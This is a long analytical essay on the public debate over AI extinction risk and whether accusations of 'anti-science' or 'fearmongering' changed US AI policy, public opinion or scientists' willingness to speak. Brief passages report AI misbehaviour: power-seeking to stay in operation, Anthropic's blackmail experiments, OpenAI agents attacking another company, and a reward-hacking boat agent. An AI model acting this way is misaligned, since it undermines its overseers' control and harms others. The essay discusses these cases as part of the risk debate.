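Alexander replies to the first argument that, whatever intelligence is exactly, GPT-6 has more of it than GPT-3, and he sees no reason for progress to stop just below the human level. He adds that in humans, several other animals and AI models, being good at one mental task tends to go with being good at others. He also recalls that Pinker doubted in 2022 that larger models would overcome GPT-3's simple mistakes, and in 2023 that they would improve exponentially, and both doubts now look mistaken.

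Alexander makes a much stronger case in this exchange, but the improvement of GPT doesn't answer Pinker's point about experiments. A cleverer researcher still has to wait for the results of a drug trial. Hanania, who discussed the subject with Pinker by email, makes a similar argument about diminishing returns to intelligence in *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*. The need for experiments is a limit in medicine but a much weaker one in hacking, where an AI can try thousands of approaches in a day. How reassuring Pinker's first argument is therefore depends on what a dangerous AI would need to do.

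The usual reply to his second argument is that an AI doesn't have to want power for its own sake. Swoboda and colleagues explain that staying in operation and acquiring resources would help with almost any goal, since a system that is switched off can't achieve anything. Anthropic's blackmail experiments fit this reply, though a sceptic can object that the researchers had set up the conflict. Events have weakened the third argument most. OpenAI's engineers were clever, yet they released agents that attacked another company. An AI might also understand what people meant and still pursue something else.

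The fourth argument is an empirical claim about psychology. In *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker cited a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries. Among people who thought their way of life would probably end within a century, most agreed that the outlook was grim and that people should therefore put themselves and their loved ones first. The survey doesn't show that warnings caused this attitude, and the warnings of September 2026 led to marches and proposals for legislation.

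Pinker's complaint about numerical estimates of extinction risk is fairer. He calls them "moods with decimal points", according to Robbins (2026) in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), Pinker notes that Alexander has put the chance of extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, reports that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put it above 10 per cent within a decade. Listeners learn more from a number than from "perhaps", but nobody has a method for calculating this one, and a percentage can make a guess look like a measurement.

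Pinker also makes an unfair point about dates. He writes that *AI 2027* gave 2027 as the most likely year, and that it was only six weeks away. But that was its most likely year for the arrival of human-level AI. The passage he quotes sets the killing in mid-2030.

Both men mixed these arguments with attacks. Pinker denied ever calling Alexander names and wrote that "attacking an idea should not be confused with attacking a person". That is a good rule, and calling a scenario "preposterous", as he did, follows it. But he had not always followed it. In a 2023 passage that the economist Tyler Cowen quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), Pinker called discussions of existential risk from AI "unmoored" from several sciences, which is a criticism of method. But he also said that the people involved overlapped with the rationalist and effective altruist communities,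 and that those communities had "jumped the shark".

Alexander was ruder. He called Pinker's public writing "dishonorable" and said it would be satisfying to read Pinker's own words to him on a stage and watch him "squirm". He also accused Pinker of saying, or promoting others who said, that the worriers were afraid only because they were male and could not be trusted because of their "unconventional lifestyles". Readers could check the posts to see whether Pinker promoted such remarks. If he did, Alexander was right to object, but the remarks would have no bearing on whether Pinker is right about intelligence.

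Robbins, writing as a parody of Ayn Rand, noticed that the two men agree on more than their tone suggests. Both think AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it, and neither wants a ban, but they disagree about what kind of machine it is.

### Objections that accuse nobody

The economist Albert Hirschman, in his 1991 book *The Rhetoric of Reaction*, found that opponents of reform had relied on the same few arguments for two centuries, whether the reform was the French Revolution, votes for everyone or the welfare state. He called them perversity, futility and jeopardy. All of them apply to an AI pause:

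| Argument | General form | Applied to a pause | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perversity | The reform will worsen the problem it is meant to solve | Careful companies will stop and reckless ones will take the lead | Whether inspectors could detect cheating |
| Futility | The reform will change nothing | Somebody will build the same AI anyway | How many countries could build it, and how soon |
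| Jeopardy | The reform will endanger something valuable | Policing a pause will require surveillance and protect the largest companies | The details of the rules |

These objections can all hold even if nobody is a Luddite or a liar. Cowen gave several of them in Marginal Revolution's *Thursday assorted links* (2023), the day after the pause letter appeared. He wrote that "this is all happening anyway", that Alexander had ignored China, and that people cannot make AI much safer until they see more of the progress. The first two are futility arguments. The third supports a perversity argument because, if it is right, a pause would delay the safety research it was meant to allow. Amodei's criticism of the 2023 letter was similar.

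Hirschman noticed that the futility and perversity arguments fit together badly, because a measure that changes nothing can't also make things worse. Critics of a pause sometimes have a related problem when they argue both that China would develop equally powerful AI anyway and that a pause in America would deprive the world of cures. If the first claim is true, the world would not go without those cures for long. A critic can avoid the contradiction by arguing, for example, that China would gain a military lead and share few of the benefits.

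Hirschman found that reformers have stock arguments too, including the claim that a disaster is imminent unless people act at once. Many people who want a pause argue this way. Recognising either side's argument as a stock one doesn't refute it, since a pause might be futile and a disaster might be close.

### A test for both sides

A reader can test an accusation by removing the accused person's name, job and friends from it and seeing what is left. If nothing is left, it says nothing about the proposal. If something is left, each label needs its own kind of evidence:

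- "Anti-science" requires a well-established finding that the person rejects, or results that the person wants to suppress.
- "Fearmongering" requires a particular statement that goes further than the evidence for it.
- "Luddite", as a modern insult, requires opposition to technology in general.
- An accusation of bad faith requires some sign that the person doesn't believe what they are saying. It isn't enough that they would gain if others believed it.

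Some accusations are fair. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues report that Michael Cuenco, an editor at the journal American Affairs, called for an indefinite ban on AI and for national rules, "politically difficult to loosen", on any disruptive automation. "Luddite" nearly fits him in its modern sense, and it fits even better in its original sense because his stated reason was economic security.

Several claims by people who want AI stopped or slowed also go further than the evidence. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, write for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a halt, that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". They give reasons, so this isn't anti-science, but the conclusion depends on four steps:

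1. AI can become much more capable than people.
2. It will very probably pursue goals.
3. They will very probably be the wrong goals.
4. An AI like that would be lethal.

If each of the four steps has a 90 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is about 66 per cent. At 80 per cent each, it falls to about 41 per cent, and extinction is no longer the more likely outcome. Nobody can measure these probabilities well enough to choose between the two results.

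In March 2023 Yuval Noah Harari, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin wrote in the New York Times that half of the more than 700 AI experts surveyed put the chance of extinction or something similar at 10 per cent or more. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, of the Santa Fe Institute, pointed out that only 162 people had answered the question behind this figure. In October 2026 Alexander overreached too, when he called every theory that companies use the warnings for their own benefit "clearly false". He showed that many academics with no company affiliation share the fear, and that several company leaders held it before they founded their companies, but a company can believe a warning and still use it to win favourable rules.

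Critics' claims fail the test at least as badly. Messer (2026), in *The death of humanity*, responds to the prediction that AI will end humanity with "Everyone selling you that story is selling you something." One sincere academic would refute this, and the surveys probably include hundreds. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls the danger of extinction "a story imposed by the AI industry itself". The industry has certainly spread the story, but Bill Joy wrote about machines escaping human control in 2000, and Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, a year before OpenAI was founded. *Nature*'s editors reasonably worried about neglected harms, but they wrote "fearmongering" without showing that the warnings were exaggerated.

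In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) offers sceptics a better approach. He separates the claim that AI is heading towards automating its own development and surpassing people from claims about how fast and how far this will go. He writes that it would be wrong to dismiss people who expect superintelligence soon as charlatans, partly because they include AI pioneers and people with impressive forecasting records.

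## Has the charge changed AI policy?

Politicians have repeated parts of the anti-science charge while deciding what to do about AI. That alone doesn't show that it changed their decisions, because people often reach for an accusation after they have made up their minds. Three kinds of evidence would suggest that it made a difference:

- The person who made the decision gives the charge as a reason, preferably somewhere that other people can read it.
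- The decision comes after the charge, and similar decisions go differently where critics made the charge less or officials ignored it.
- Lobbying money, competition with China and hopes of economic growth don't explain the result equally well.

Officials rarely admit that ridicule swayed them, so the first kind of evidence could be missing even if the charge influenced policy. If a legislator decided not to write a bill for fear of looking foolish, none of the three kinds of evidence would reveal it.

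### The veto of SB 1047

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a bill that would have imposed binding safety duties on the developers of the largest AI models. Senate Bill 1047, by the Democratic state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to send safety plans to the state attorney general and be able to switch their models off, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The attorney general could have held them liable for harm or imminent threats to public safety. The bill's supporters faced much the same accusations as people who want a pause, although the bill would not have paused anything.

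Shortly before the final vote in the state Assembly, KQED's *California's Most Contested AI Bill Is Up for a Vote* reported that prominent people in the industry, including many who had raised safety concerns themselves, were dismissing the worries behind the bill as science fiction. Andrew Ng complained that the bill regulated "hypothetical risks of the technology rather than concrete risks of actual applications". Fortune (2024) reported that Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, responded to a list of supporters with links to effective altruism by writing "EA just doing EA things".

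Members of Congress from California were more polite. Nancy Pelosi called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed". Zoe Lofgren, who had warned of theocracy in the 2001 cloning debate, wrote to Wiener that the bill was "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks" and largely ignored "demonstrable" ones such as discrimination and deepfakes. In the letter, which the House Science Committee Democrats published, she also objected that developers' liability would depend on standard safety tests that did not exist yet, an objection that someone who shared all of Wiener's fears could have made.

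Other opponents objected on economic grounds. According to Fortune (2024), the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li wrote that the bill would "harm our budding AI ecosystem", especially small developers, while Yoshua Bengio called it "a positive and reasonable step". Silicon Republic's *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill* reported fears among investors and start-ups that the bill would damage California's technology economy and reduce competition.

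The legislature heard all this for months and passed the bill overwhelmingly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. In his message to the state senators, Newsom (2024) gave three main grounds:

1. The bill covered only the most expensive models, so it might give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller, specialised models became just as dangerous.
2. It took no account of whether anyone was using a model in a risky setting, and applied strict standards even to basic functions.
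3. Regulation had to rest on "empirical evidence and science" and keep up with the technology.

Newsom called the bill well-intentioned and did not question anyone's motives. He disagreed with people who said there was no problem to solve, and agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

The veto message therefore repeated none of the personal accusations, but it may reflect the complaint about speculation. In it, Newsom praised federal work against "demonstrable risks to public safety", and Lofgren had used the word "demonstrable" for the risks she thought the bill neglected. Twelve days before the veto, at a conference run by the software company Salesforce, he had asked which of AI's risks were demonstrable and which were hypothetical. He had evidently adopted the distinction that opponents were drawing. But calling risks speculative is a fairly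 mild criticism of method, which he could accept without thinking that the bill's supporters were cranks.

His first objection, that small models may be as dangerous as large ones, also doesn't fit the charge well, because the obvious remedy is a broader bill. People who considered the danger science fiction wanted no bill at all, and start-ups would have disliked a broader one even more.

Economic interests explain the veto at least as well. Newsom pointed out that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and worried about "curtailing the very innovation" that serves the public. Michigan Public (2024) likewise reported a concern that strict rules could burden the state's companies in a global race. Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's blog, notes that OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed the bill, while Elon Musk's xAI supported it and Anthropic came to support it after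 Wiener accepted some of its suggestions. Many opponents had called the bill a plot by big AI companies to capture their regulator, and Alexander says the three companies' opposition proved them "exactly wrong". That overstates the point, since two companies did support the bill, but it is hard to see an industry plot in a bill that most of the industry's giants opposed.

### The laws that passed a year later

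In September 2025 Newsom signed another of Wiener's bills, SB 53. It requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, to report serious safety incidents to the state and to protect whistleblowers. It doesn't require them to be able to shut a model down.

Comparing the two bills helps to show which of Newsom's reasons mattered. Both covered only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so SB 53 also leaves out the small, specialised models that had worried him in 2024, and he signed it anyway. The bills differed mainly in the burden they placed on companies. Newsom had also received advice from a group of experts he appointed after the veto, co-led by Fei-Fei Li, which recommended more transparency in June 2025. Because he had asked for evidence and science, Wiener could respond with a different bill. Wiener could not have done that if Newsom had decided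 that the bill's supporters were a cult.

New York followed in December 2025, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act, another transparency law for the largest developers. Legislative leaders had agreed to changes that brought it closer to California's law.

Critics accused supporters of state AI laws of spreading fear in 2025 much as they had in 2024, and two governors still signed bills. Nobody has measured how often critics made the charge in each year, so the comparison is rough. But if the charge was about as common in both, it can't explain why one bill failed and the others passed, whereas differences in the duties the bills imposed can.

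### Hand-wringing and fear-mongering

The charge is more likely to have affected federal policy, because federal officials made it themselves. On February 11, 2025, Vice President JD Vance told an international AI summit in Paris that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, and that conferences like this one tended to be "too self-conscious, too risk-averse", according to The Spectator's *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*. The Washington Times (2025) quotes his best-known line: "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety."

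"Hand-wringing" is a mild form of the charge, since it suggests that people worry because they are timid. Vance went on to question motives, saying that when "a massive incumbent" asks for safety rules, officials should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent (All Global News, *JD Vance on AI*). This is sound advice, but most of the incumbents had lobbied against SB 1047 a few months earlier. He also said that not "all concerns about safety go out the window" (The Daily Signal, 2025).

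The speech came too late to have caused the policy change it described, because President Trump had revoked President Biden's executive order on AI three weeks earlier, on his first day back in office. The Republican platform had promised this the previous July. Business groups had wanted something similar. Richards (2025), of the US Chamber of Commerce, welcomed the speech as "a much-needed paradigm shift" that matched the Chamber's own goals of growth through AI.

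The clearest sign of the charge's influence is the renaming of the US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department turned into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, justified the change at the time with an accusation of bad faith, saying that people had for too long used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". But the renamed centre went on testing models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, so the accusation changed its name more than its work. Britain had already renamed its own AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, three days after Vance spoke, which is probably too soon for the speech to have been the cause.

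The most direct accusation from the White House came that autumn. On October 13, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had published "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear", a talk he gave in Berkeley. In *Import AI 431*, Clark (2025) compares humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom. When the child turns on the light, they turn out to be clothes on a chair. But when people turn on the light with AI, Clark says, they find "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine".

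Clark gives some evidence for this. In 2016 he and Amodei described an OpenAI program that was supposed to race a boat in a video game. It never finished the race, because it could score more by circling in one spot and hitting the same targets, even though the boat kept catching fire. Clark thinks today's models have the same basic problem, because their developers still can't specify exactly what they want. He adds that new models show signs of recognising what they are, and that AI has begun to help build its successors. He says he is optimistic about the technology but also "deeply afraid".

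David Sacks, then the White House's "AI czar", replied the next day that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" that was harming start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Clark told Bloomberg that he found the attack "perplexing". He said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas and expressed its differences in a "substantive, fact-forward way" (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). He compared transparency rules to the labels on food and medicine, and said that thresholds could exempt small companies.

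Each man had a point. Clark does try to make people afraid in his talk, and the word "creature" claims more than his example of a boat that chases points can support. He also told his listeners that a public crisis would give policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things", which a suspicious reader could take as a plan. And he too questioned motives, saying that some people were spending "tremendous amounts of money" to persuade the public that AI is only a tool. But he asked people to force companies, including his own, to publish data on jobs, mental health and the misbehaviour of their models. Such rules would be a poor way to crush start-ups if they applied only to the largest developers, as those in SB 53 do. Anthropic was the only major AI company to support that bill publicly.

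On December 11, 2025, after Sacks made his accusation, Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. But the campaign against those laws began before the quarrel with Clark. The House had passed a ten-year ban on enforcing them in May, and the Senate had removed it in July by 99 votes to 1. Trump justified his order by citing the cost of complying with fifty different sets of rules and the need to lead the world in AI. Investors in AI had already been asking for a single national standard on the same grounds, so Sacks's accusation isn't needed to explain the order.

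### Restrictions in June, "hoax" in September

By the summer of 2026 the same administration was restricting AI models. In June Trump signed an order creating a voluntary framework for the government to examine the most capable models for up to 30 days before release. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and it let them return on July 1. OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. In October 2026 Lawfare called this a "de facto" licensing system, but noted that the order itself disclaims any licensing requirement.

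Trump's rhetoric hardened only after this. On September 13, the day after Amodei asked the industry to slow down, reporters questioned Trump at his golf resort in Ireland. He said "negative forces" were predicting things that would not happen, but that he was not against some guardrails, according to *Trump warns against slowing down AI* (Duster, 2026).

The next day he published six posts on his social network. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reported that in one he called it a hoax that AI was "taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad". He called himself "the Hoax Buster" and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026) adds that he considered the fears "even wilder" than "the Global Warming Scam" and the investigation of his campaign's links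 to Russia, and called AI's opponents "Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers".

Trump made a strange version of the anti-science charge when he linked people who worry about AI to people who worry about the climate and treated the link as discrediting. The evidence that people are warming the planet is overwhelming, so a reader who accepts it would see the comparison as favorable, though it is not evidence about AI either way.

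Trump also disagreed with his adviser Sacks about why AI companies want regulation. Sacks says they want it because it would enrich them, but Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". If regulation would ruin Amodei's company, he is not asking for it out of greed. In the same series of posts, Trump boasted that his administration had already stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things, which contradicts the claim that everything bad about AI is a hoax.

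He might answer that the June restrictions dealt with hackers and foreign users, and that only robot takeovers are imaginary. That position would be coherent, and many people who know the subject well hold it. But it would not be an argument against most of the proposed regulations, because inspecting models for dangerous hacking abilities is useful whether or not a model might ever act on its own.

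These posts come closest of all the cases to passing the first test, because Trump, who had the power to decide, publicly repeated the charge as a reason for refusing to act. They do much worse on the other tests. Trump had opposed most AI regulation since taking office, long before the September warnings, and in the same posts he gave other reasons, including the race with China and the economic value of data centres. In *I am the Hoax Buster*, Basu (2026) lists those two reasons along with a booming stock market and technology executives competing for the president's attention. Basu thinks the change in September was how personally Trump took the matter.

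### A task force and some guardrails

On September 29, fifteen days after the posts, Trump met the heads of the leading AI companies and signed an accord with them. NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) lists Amodei, whom Trump had accused of pretending to be a "perfect little angel", among the signers. The companies promised to set up internal controls, have an outside auditor check them, and have a committee of each company's board read the results. The signers added that it might make sense "over time" to turn these steps into law.

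The accord is voluntary, or "morally binding" in Trump's words, and the companies were already doing some of what it calls for. Trump said the same day that he would "never stifle the growth" of the technology. Still, the outside audits are close to the first step of Amodei's plan, and Trump would have had no need for them if he believed his own posts.

On October 4 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It was to consult consumers, religious organisations and public interest groups as well as AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). In an interview that CBS broadcast on November 8, Trump said, "I don't mind guardrails," as long as they did not put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China. He was also open to working with Democrats on safeguards,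 according to Reuters's *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). Eleven days later he warned other leaders against robust regulations that would "stifle" the industry, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026).

China comes up in nearly all of these statements, while the claim that AI's dangers are a hoax comes and goes. That suggests fear of losing a race with China held back regulation more than any belief that the danger was invented. Electoral politics probably explains much of the softening. Voters of both parties were angry about data centres, and AI had become a liability for Republicans before the midterms.

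The posts may have had a smaller effect, on other Republicans. Stan (2026) reports in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* that Vance and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, backed the president, while Democrats called on Congress to act. A Republican considering a safety bill now had to contradict a party leader who had called the whole subject a hoax. But Congress was already deadlocked, so it would be hard to tell whether the word "hoax" had delayed a bill or the bill would have stalled anyway.

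### Congress after the midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in November 2026 and take control in January. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Transformer, a publication on AI policy, judged that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also found that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly and that groups in favour of safety rules did well. Candidates who asked for regulation had been told for two months that they had fallen for a hoax, but there is little sign that voters punished them for their position. Beyond that, the election is weak evidence, because with such a large swing to the Democrats many candidates would have won whatever they had said about AI.

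By December 4 members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on the most advanced AI, which Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All of them would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ as follows:

| Proposal | Main sponsor | What sets it apart |
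|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (a draft for discussion) | One Republican backer among its supporters | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for what models do to third parties, and a power to limit how fast capabilities grow |

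The last of these powers writes pacing into a bill. Two years earlier, Newsom had vetoed a bill that would have required much less. Opponents have made the charge throughout those two years while the proposals have become stronger, so it has not kept restraint off the agenda. The attack on Hugging Face and the appeals from company heads shaped that agenda far more than anything critics said about either.

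The charge might still stop a law, since any of these bills would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto. If he vetoes one, his message will be worth comparing with Newsom's. A message about hoaxes would be the best evidence yet that the charge had changed policy, while one about China would support the rival explanation.

### What the public wants

The charge might also work indirectly, by persuading voters that people who want to slow AI down are not worth hearing. If so, it has had little visible success. In April 2023, a few days after the pause letter appeared, YouGov asked 20,810 American adults about a six-month pause, and 69 per cent supported it. Four later surveys of American adults, by Rethink Priorities, the AI Policy Institute, Gallup and the Future of Life Institute, all found more people on the side of caution:

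| Survey | People asked | For caution | For the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, 2023 | 2,444 | 51% supported a pause on some AI research | 25% opposed it |
| AI Policy Institute, 2023 | 1,001 | 72% wanted to slow AI development | 8% wanted to speed it up |
| Gallup, 2025 | 3,128 | 80% wanted safety rules even if AI developed more slowly | 9% wanted speed even if that meant fewer rules |
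| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | 2,000 | 64% wanted no superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or ever | 5% wanted it as fast as possible |

The survey questions differ too much to show a trend. Support for a pause fell from 69 to 51 per cent between two surveys a few weeks apart, but the different wording is a more likely explanation than a sudden change in opinion. Two of the sponsors, the AI Policy Institute and the Future of Life Institute, campaign for stricter rules. However, the largest majority in favour of going slower came from a survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, which exists to help America stay ahead of China in technology and so had no obvious reason to want that result.

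All these surveys predate Trump's posts and the attack on Hugging Face. In its September 2026 poll, Politico asked about the danger of AI but not about slowing it down. To find out whether the posts changed anyone's mind, a pollster would have needed to ask the same people the same question before and after September 14, and to report Republicans' answers separately, since they were the most likely to follow the president.

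In the surveys, most people say they want more caution, which weakens the explanation that Congress has done so little because voters think the worriers are cranks. But expressing that view to a pollster requires no commitment, and few of them seem to have chosen a candidate on that basis in November. Legislators can ignore a large majority without strong feelings on the issue, especially when a small, rich minority has them.

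### Do dismissive labels change minds?

No well-known experiment has tested how the label "doomer", "alarmist" or "Luddite" affects people's opinions about AI. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments measured the effect of warnings about AI, not of insults to the people who give them. The closest studies are about other labels and subjects.

The most relevant study may be *Some Dare Call It Conspiracy*, in which the psychologist Michael Wood (2016) tested whether calling something a conspiracy theory makes people doubt it. He first asked 150 people how likely various claims were, calling the claims "conspiracy theories" for some people and "ideas" for others. He then showed 802 people a news story about an invented political scandal, with or without the label. The label made no significant difference in either experiment. Karen Douglas, Jan-Willem van Prooijen and Robbie Sutton (2022) later found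 signs of the reverse effect, that people apply the label to claims they already disbelieve. If "doomer" works the same way, listeners mostly learn from it which side the speaker is on.

Some personal attacks can lower belief in a claim, though. Ralph Barnes and colleagues (2018) showed scientific claims to 439 students and then to 199 other adults, adding criticism of the evidence to some claims and criticism of the scientist to others. Accusing the scientist of a conflict of interest lowered belief in the claim about as much as criticizing the evidence did. Calling the scientist poorly educated or sloppy had little effect. The effect of such attacks could be weaker or stronger in politics, because the participants had no stake in the claims and had never heard of the scientists, whereas many Americans already have opinions about Musk and Altman.

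If the result carries over to AI, Sacks's claim that Anthropic profits from fear would have an effect, but LeCun's claim that Amodei is deluded would not. Stereotypes may matter too. In *The ironic impact of activists*, Nadia Bashir and colleagues (2013) found that people were less willing to adopt environmentally friendly habits on the advice of a typical activist, the kind who holds rallies outside chemical laboratories, than on the same advice from someone less stereotypical. A marcher with a "Freeze AI" placard fits that stereotype much more closely than a computer scientist with a Turing Award.

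Researchers could test the charge's effect directly and cheaply by showing several thousand people the same proposal for a pause. Some would then read a reply disputing the evidence, some a reply calling the people proposing it doomers, some a claim that those people stand to make money, and some no reply at all. However, the results would describe ordinary voters, whereas a governor, a president or a few hundred legislators made every decision described here, and they also hear from lobbyists and donors.

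## Has the charge made scientists less willing to speak?

Even if accusations of doom-mongering persuade few voters, scientists hear them, including those who have not yet spoken in public. If some scientists then keep quiet about a danger they believe in, lawyers would call this a chilling effect, which occurs when people refrain from lawful speech or research because they fear the consequences. The effect is hard to measure because nobody can count the times scientists decided not to speak.

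A scientist who worries about AI might stay silent for at least four reasons:

- Ridicule: colleagues may decide that she is a crank.
- Money: she may lose her job, her grant or her shares.
- Law: a contract may forbid her to criticise her employer or reveal what she knows.
- Harassment: strangers may threaten her.

Of the pressures that might keep scientists quiet, only ridicule comes directly from calling people Luddites or doomers. The charge could add to the other pressures, for instance if a funder believes it, but an employer can enforce a contract whether or not it believes the charge. Some scientists may also be silent because they aren't worried.

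### What scientists in other fields did

The best measurements come from outside AI. In 2002 and 2003 the sociologist Joanna Kempner interviewed 41 academics, mostly at leading American universities, about research they considered too sensitive or taboo to do. They were among 95 people she and her colleagues had approached, and included microbiologists, neuroscientists, sociologists, and drug and alcohol researchers. When the first results appeared in Science in 2005, CBS News reported that half of the interviewees felt constrained by formal limits, such as the ban on federal money for most work on embryonic stem cells, and that even more felt constrained by unspoken rules.

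Kempner, Merz and Bosk (2011) explain in *Forbidden Knowledge* that scientists learn the unspoken rules from "cautionary tales" they tell one another about colleagues whose work got them into trouble. One interviewee described a man who lost his state funding after officials discovered he was studying whether alcoholics could drink in moderation, and who then "just totally got out of the field". Interviewees mentioned the expectation of punishment more often than any other constraint, so a single attack can discourage many people who are never attacked themselves.

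The interviewees enjoyed controversy with other scientists but dreaded controversy with officials or the public, which took up their time and threatened their funding. If AI researchers are similar, LeCun's insults will have silenced fewer of them than President Trump's posts about a hoax. But only one of the 41 interviewees was a computer scientist. The sample also left out anyone whom controversy had driven from the profession, because all of the interviewees had built successful careers.

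Kempner then studied researchers whom politicians had attacked. In July 2003 Patrick Toomey, a Republican congressman, proposed an amendment to cancel five NIH grants, four of them for research on sexual behaviour. "Who thinks up this stuff?" he asked. The amendment failed by two votes. That October a congressional staff member sent NIH, apparently by accident, a list of more than 250 grants, most of them on sexual behaviour and drug use. A conservative Christian lobbying group later said that it had compiled the list. NIH reviewed and defended every grant, and cancelled none.

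Kempner (2008), in *The Chilling Effect*, surveyed all 162 researchers involved, about three years after the attacks. Of these, 82 replied, or 51 per cent:

| Reaction | Share of the 82 |
|---|---|
| Agreed that the controversy had a "chilling effect" | 71% |
| Felt nervous, fearful or "paranoid" about the political climate | 54% |
| Removed "red flag" words from later grant proposals | 51% |
| Became more likely to seek money outside NIH | 25% |
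| Dropped a study or did not renew it | 17% |
| Reframed a study to make it less sensitive | 7% |

Most of these researchers continued their work but disguised it. "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'," one wrote. But about one in six gave up a study, although nobody had lost a grant. Four people changed their careers, including one who left academic research.

Toomey had combined ridicule with a threat to the researchers' money, so the survey can't separate the effects of the two. It also relied on people's memories and had no comparison group of researchers who hadn't been attacked, so Kempner writes that it cannot show that the controversy caused the changes. The people who replied may not have been typical, which could bias the results in either direction. Three people refused to take part because they feared the data would be subpoenaed, while eight were eager to help.

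AI researchers who depended on American public grants had a similar reason to choose their words carefully in the autumn of 2026. The president had just called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax, so a proposal about "security" presumably looked safer than one about AI takeover.

### Threats against COVID-19 researchers

Death threats can silence people who don't mind looking foolish. In 2021, 321 scientists who had spoken to the media about COVID-19 answered a survey by the journal Nature. *Raising concern over intimidation of scientists in the pandemic*, the publisher's account of the survey, reports that 15 per cent had received death threats and 22 per cent threats of physical or sexual violence. Nature and several national science media centres sent the invitations, and scientists chose whether to answer, so people with bad experiences may be overrepresented.

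According to Asia Research News, which carries the text of Nature's report, more than 40 per cent of the scientists had suffered emotional or psychological distress after commenting publicly. Those whom trolls attacked most often were the most likely to say that it had affected their willingness to speak. Yet 85 per cent called their dealings with the media mostly positive.

Scimex's *Half of Covid-19 researchers say they never experienced harassment until the pandemic* summarises a larger survey by the journal Science, which invited 9,585 researchers who had published on COVID-19 and received 510 replies, about 5 per cent. Of those who replied, 38 per cent reported at least one type of attack, and only a small minority reported intense harassment. If no one who ignored the survey had been attacked, the share among all those invited would be about 2 per cent. That assumption is extreme, but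 it shows how little anyone can conclude about a whole profession from such a low response rate.

Many of the attackers thought the pandemic was a hoax or that vaccines were dangerous. Scientists would call such people anti-science, so the accusation and the harassment came from opposite sides.

In the dispute over gain-of-function research, defenders and critics both described pressure to keep quiet. Danielle Anderson, an Australian virologist who had worked at the Wuhan laboratory, received many abusive messages after she criticised an early article about a possible leak. The 2024 Journal of Virology article that blamed an "anti-science movement" also complained of attacks on researchers. On the other side, the molecular biologist Alina Chan, who wanted the laboratory investigated, told NBC News in 2021 that scientists had been afraid to call publicly for an investigation because they might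 seem to be helping Trump and racists.

Anderson suffered harassment, whereas the scientists Chan described feared for their reputations, and that fear is much closer to what an accusation of being anti-science would produce. The Lancet statement of February 2020 condemned "conspiracy theories", so they had good reason to expect ridicule. Neither woman's account shows how many people stayed silent, and both women kept speaking.

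### Private worries about AI

Two years before the pause letter, *AI Risk Skepticism*, a 2021 review by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, listed reasons why people in the field might avoid discussing AI's risks. Some argued that talk of danger could lose researchers their funding, bring regulation or start another "AI winter", a period when investors and governments lose interest in AI. Yampolskiy also suspected that many researchers associated any mention of risk with *The Terminator* and therefore with pseudoscience. He was guessing at what his colleagues thought, but if he was right, this would be a clear case of ridicule discouraging researchers from speaking.

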